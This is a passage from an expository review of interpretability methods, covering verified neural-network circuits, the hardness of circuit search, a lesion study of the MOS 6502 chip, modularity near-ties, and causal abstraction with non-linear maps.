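Anani and colleagues tested the method on three image models (two ResNets and a vision transformer) and on GPT-2 small. On images from unfamiliar settings, certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they used up to 80 per cent fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The circuit for "African crocodile" kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs.

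Most of the computation goes into running the search many times, which is feasible for models of this size. But the guarantee covers only whether the components stay the same, not whether they reproduce the model's behaviour. An algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten neurons would satisfy it. If nearly all the photographs show crocodiles in water, the certificate could also cover a neuron that responds to water. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence for the circuits than the certificate is.

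### Circuits with proofs of faithfulness

Hadad and colleagues require a circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the model's for every image in a small region around the given ones, instead of testing sample images. To guarantee this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs.

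They compared greedy pruning based on samples with greedy pruning based on this check. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) or traffic signs (GTSRB), or process images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others.

| Images | Average size, sampled | Faithful throughout the region, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
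|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits are faithful throughout the region, because the method accepts only circuits that are. On average, they have only one to three more components than the sampled circuits, so most of the sampled circuits were close to a faithful one but lacked some components. Verification takes longer than pruning by samples, which took less than half a second on average.

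In these tests, Hadad and colleagues set the neurons outside the circuit to zero. A second version lets those neurons take any activity that images in a region could produce. Circuits found by setting the outside neurons to zero or to their average passed this second version 33 to 63 per cent of the time. The verified circuits were similar in size and took 3 to 90 minutes to find.

The guarantee lies between local and global faithfulness. It covers infinitely many images, but only ones very similar to those the researcher started with. A circuit for one picture of a stop sign could still fail on a stop sign seen from another angle.

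Hadad and colleagues also explain that greedy pruning does find a minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, because component 1 is a faithful circuit but components 1 and 2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combination of their two checks guarantees the property if every mixture of activities from different inputs counts as something the network could produce. This is a demanding condition, because the activity in each layer of a real network depends on the layer before. Where it holds, pruning needs only one check per component, but each check is a verification problem that may take a long time.

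### Are trained networks hard cases?

Adolfi and colleagues' results concern the worst case. They accept that trained networks may have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against this, because researchers keep reporting circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

A heuristic can fail even on an easy problem, which weakens this evidence. In the toy network, greedy pruning stops at five components and misses the smallest circuit, which is easy to find by trying all 64 subsets. To establish that trained networks are hard cases, researchers would need to show that better algorithms fail on them too.

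Adolfi and colleagues also argue that no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to solve the hard searches correctly on all but a small number of networks. But trained networks are a tiny share of all possible networks, so they could all be among the exceptions. Many of the proofs also require the circuit to reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly, while most researchers accept a circuit whose output is close to the model's. Adolfi and colleagues leave such approximations for future work. They also leave open whether it is hard to find a minimal circuit of any size.

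Hadad and colleagues test this more directly by looking for blocking sets, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member. If adding components never makes a circuit unfaithful, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set. Finding it is the same NP-hard problem as finding the fewest mutations that account for every patient, but modern solvers often handle it well. Using only blocking sets of up to three components, they calculate a minimum size for any faithful circuit.

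In some runs, greedy pruning found a circuit exactly as small as the calculated lower limit, so no smaller circuit was possible. The search was therefore not hard in those cases, despite the worst-case theorems. In other runs the circuit was larger than the limit, either because pruning had left it too large or because the limit was too low. The networks tested were small vision networks, and current verification programs can't handle the largest models, so we can't yet use this test to determine whether circuits in a commercial language model are hard to find.

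## Can the tests mislead, or approve several decompositions at once?

Passing a test is a reason to trust a decomposition only if a wrong one would have failed. Researchers can check this by running the test on a system whose modules they already know.

### A chip with known parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections from photographs, so anyone can simulate the chip exactly. Its organisation is also well known. One part decodes instructions, registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit combines them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates of a few transistors each.

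Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered for only one or two games.

A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs make a perfect double dissociation. A neuropsychologist might wrongly conclude that the chip has a module for each game. The transistors do small jobs, such as part of an addition, and some of those jobs are needed in one game but not in another. Sternberg's warning about confusing tasks with processes applies here, because starting a game is a task that uses most of the chip. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative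 if the chip had repeated a single operation.

Jonas and Kording's other methods did little better. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though none had a direct role in setting it. Another method tests whether one region of the chip influences another by checking whether the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The clock and this signal are real features of the chip, but they explain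 very little of how it computes.

Jonas and Kording give several reasons why their analysis did not reveal the chip's real organisation. They simulated only the start of each game, so many of the chip's operations never occurred. The method that found the six patterns is linear, but transistors behave nonlinearly. It also ignores hierarchy, so it could not show adders inside an arithmetic unit.

The chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, because neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors do, and can sometimes take over from damaged neighbours. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains calls for scepticism. But they reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has only one type of transistor, has no randomness, and lets an experimenter reach every part.

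A single transistor may also be too small a target. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers hit with hammers. The ones with faulty displays all have damage to the video card, so she correctly concludes that the display needs the card. She has found a real module, although she still doesn't know how it works. Jonas and Kording similarly concede that disabling a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this amounts to understanding.

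A more serious objection is that the games differ in their software. A general-purpose processor does different things because it reads different instructions from memory, so we shouldn't expect its hardware to contain a module for each game. A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so task-specific modules are more plausible there. The chip study therefore shows that a double dissociation can mislead, but not how often it does so in neural networks.

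### Many divisions with nearly the same score

A test can also approve so many decompositions that it fails to choose between them. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) reports this problem with the modularity score Q. In a ring of 24 five-node cliques, grouping neighbouring cliques in pairs gives the maximum score, 0.8712, because of the resolution limit, but keeping each clique separate scores almost as high, at 0.8674.

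There are two ways to pair up the cliques around the ring. Both have the maximum score, but every clique has a different partner in each. An exact solver could return either one with no indication that the other exists. Merging any one pair raises Q by only about 0.0003, so all 103,682 divisions into single cliques and neighbouring pairs score between 0.8674 and 0.8712.

Near-ties also occur in networks where merging modules lowers the score. If a network has k groups with about the same total degree, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. With more groups, this penalty shrinks and the number of possible mergers grows. Good and colleagues show that connected groups can be combined in at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways, or 524,288 for 20 groups. Some of these combinations, such as merging everything, score badly, but in the ring the number of divisions within 10 per cent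 of the maximum still grows exponentially with the number of cliques. Adding modules therefore makes it easier to find a high-scoring division but harder to find the best one.

The problem is more serious when the competing divisions disagree about the main modules and not only the small ones. Good and colleagues found this in the 482-node metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. They sampled many high-scoring divisions of the network and measured the average difference between them. When they merged all but the nine largest groups in each division, the average difference fell by only 0.05 per cent. When they kept only the two largest groups separate, almost half of the difference remained.

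One remedy is to look for a consensus among many high-scoring divisions. A researcher counts how often each pair of nodes is together, then groups the nodes that usually are. In the ring, two nodes from the same clique are together in both of the best divisions, while nodes from neighbouring cliques are together in only one. Grouping nodes that are together more than half the time therefore recovers the 24 cliques, which neither of the best divisions does. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) discusses consensus as a practical way for brain researchers to handle near-ties.

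A consensus depends on which divisions the researcher collects. For the bacterium, the average density of modules varied less than half as much between Louvain's divisions as between those from a slower random search, so a consensus of Louvain runs could look more certain than it should. Consensus also does not prove that the modules are real, since Peixoto found substantial agreement among high-scoring divisions of a random network.

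### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in interpretability research single out one explanation of a neural network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they tested the two main strategies researchers use.

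One strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they looked for ways to treat every neuron as a logic gate. A neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only activity above 1.5.

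The paper's overview diagram gives 25 consistent interpretations, but its text gives an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Even the correct total would overstate how much the interpretations disagree. An appendix lists 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Many of them agree on every neuron's value for all four inputs and differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of signals it never receives. If we count those as the same, six interpretations remain, which is still too many for someone who wants to know what each neuron computes.

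The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one algorithm for XOR computes P AND R, where P is "at least one input is on" and R is "the inputs are not both on". Another checks whether only the first input is on, checks whether only the second is on, and combines the answers with OR.

Researchers test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions, which resemble the patching described earlier. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain neurons carry R. Researchers run the network on the inputs 0, 1, for which R is 1, and record the activity of those neurons. They then run it on 1, 1, for which R is 0, but give those neurons the recorded activity. P is still 1, so the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1, and the network's output should too if the hypothesis is correct. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which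 the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Méloux and colleagues tested these two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. More than one mapping may be correct. In the appendix's network, two different neurons each pass the test for computing P, and both could actually compute it.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

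They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all its circuits, but its last few layers contained 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Do language models have the same problem?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly identical signals at the output. If the model's top answer scores clearly above the alternatives, the small differences between these signals don't change the prediction.

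Experiments also find multiple circuits, but their results differ on whether those circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that changing the inputs produced circuits with different components but interchangeable functions, which suggests that a model has several ways to reach the same answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found circuits that were not interchangeable, so an analyst's choices can change what the explanation implies.

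Whether a test approves several decompositions may also depend on the question put to the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that were sufficient for an answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative sufficient subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### When the map does the work

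Interchange interventions come from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, so that interventions on one have the same effects as matching interventions on the other. Each of the algorithm's variables may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an invertible map to convert a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of these, and convert the result back. They usually require the map to be linear, but the theory does not.

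Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any network can be matched with any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as it is for sentences.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
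- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The proof works because a layer's activity identifies the input. An unrestricted map can use this to compute the algorithm's result and store it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can return whatever activity makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's output. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm. Similarly, someone could claim that a wall clock plays chess if they had a codebook that translated every position of the hands into a good move. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational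 Explanation* (2025) connects the result to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who worried that a loose enough definition of implementation would let almost any object implement any program.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether both pairs matched or both didn't. An algorithm that compared the items in each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third when the maps were linear, but fitted every layer almost perfectly when they were non-linear. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50.

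They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the model should name Anna. The proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. The maps scored 100 per cent on models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about names or giving, so the score must come mostly from the map.

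Linear maps followed the largest model's progress much more closely, approaching a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation.

Requiring a map to work on new material would probably reject some of these false matches, although the theorem does not establish how many. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names absent from its training examples, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to find the giver.

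### Three replies

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to change which name a model predicts needs an explanation that predicts the effect of a change, and may not care if another works equally well. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different points but make the same predictions. This fits Rivelli's view that a modular description should serve the observer's purpose.

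Anyone who accepts several explanations can't claim to know which algorithm the network uses. They also have less reason to trust any one explanation outside the conditions they tested. For example, two interpretations of the XOR circuit may agree on every ordinary input but make different predictions when damage produces a new combination of signals.

Another reply is to restrict the allowed maps, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if the researcher has reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. The restricted test can miss modules stored in other ways, so failing to find modules does not show that none exist. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but describes small recurrent networks that store sequences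 of symbols non-linearly.

Even restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't rule out false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Saha and colleagues' controls with random maps and shuffled answers show that a linear map doesn't always produce a separation, but they don't exclude this kind of imitation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity or sparsity still left more than one candidate.

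The remaining option is to require several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also justify leaving out the rest of the network and pass tests at several levels of description. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) further proposes that a circuit should be consistent across examples of a task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples, but they contained mostly the same blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between unrelated tasks but were not consistent across examples of the same task.

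A researcher who insists on both requirements may therefore have to reject every available circuit. Each extra test also adds computation to a search that may already be intractable. But an explanation that passes them all is less likely to have succeeded only because one test was weak, provided the tests don't all share the same assumption.
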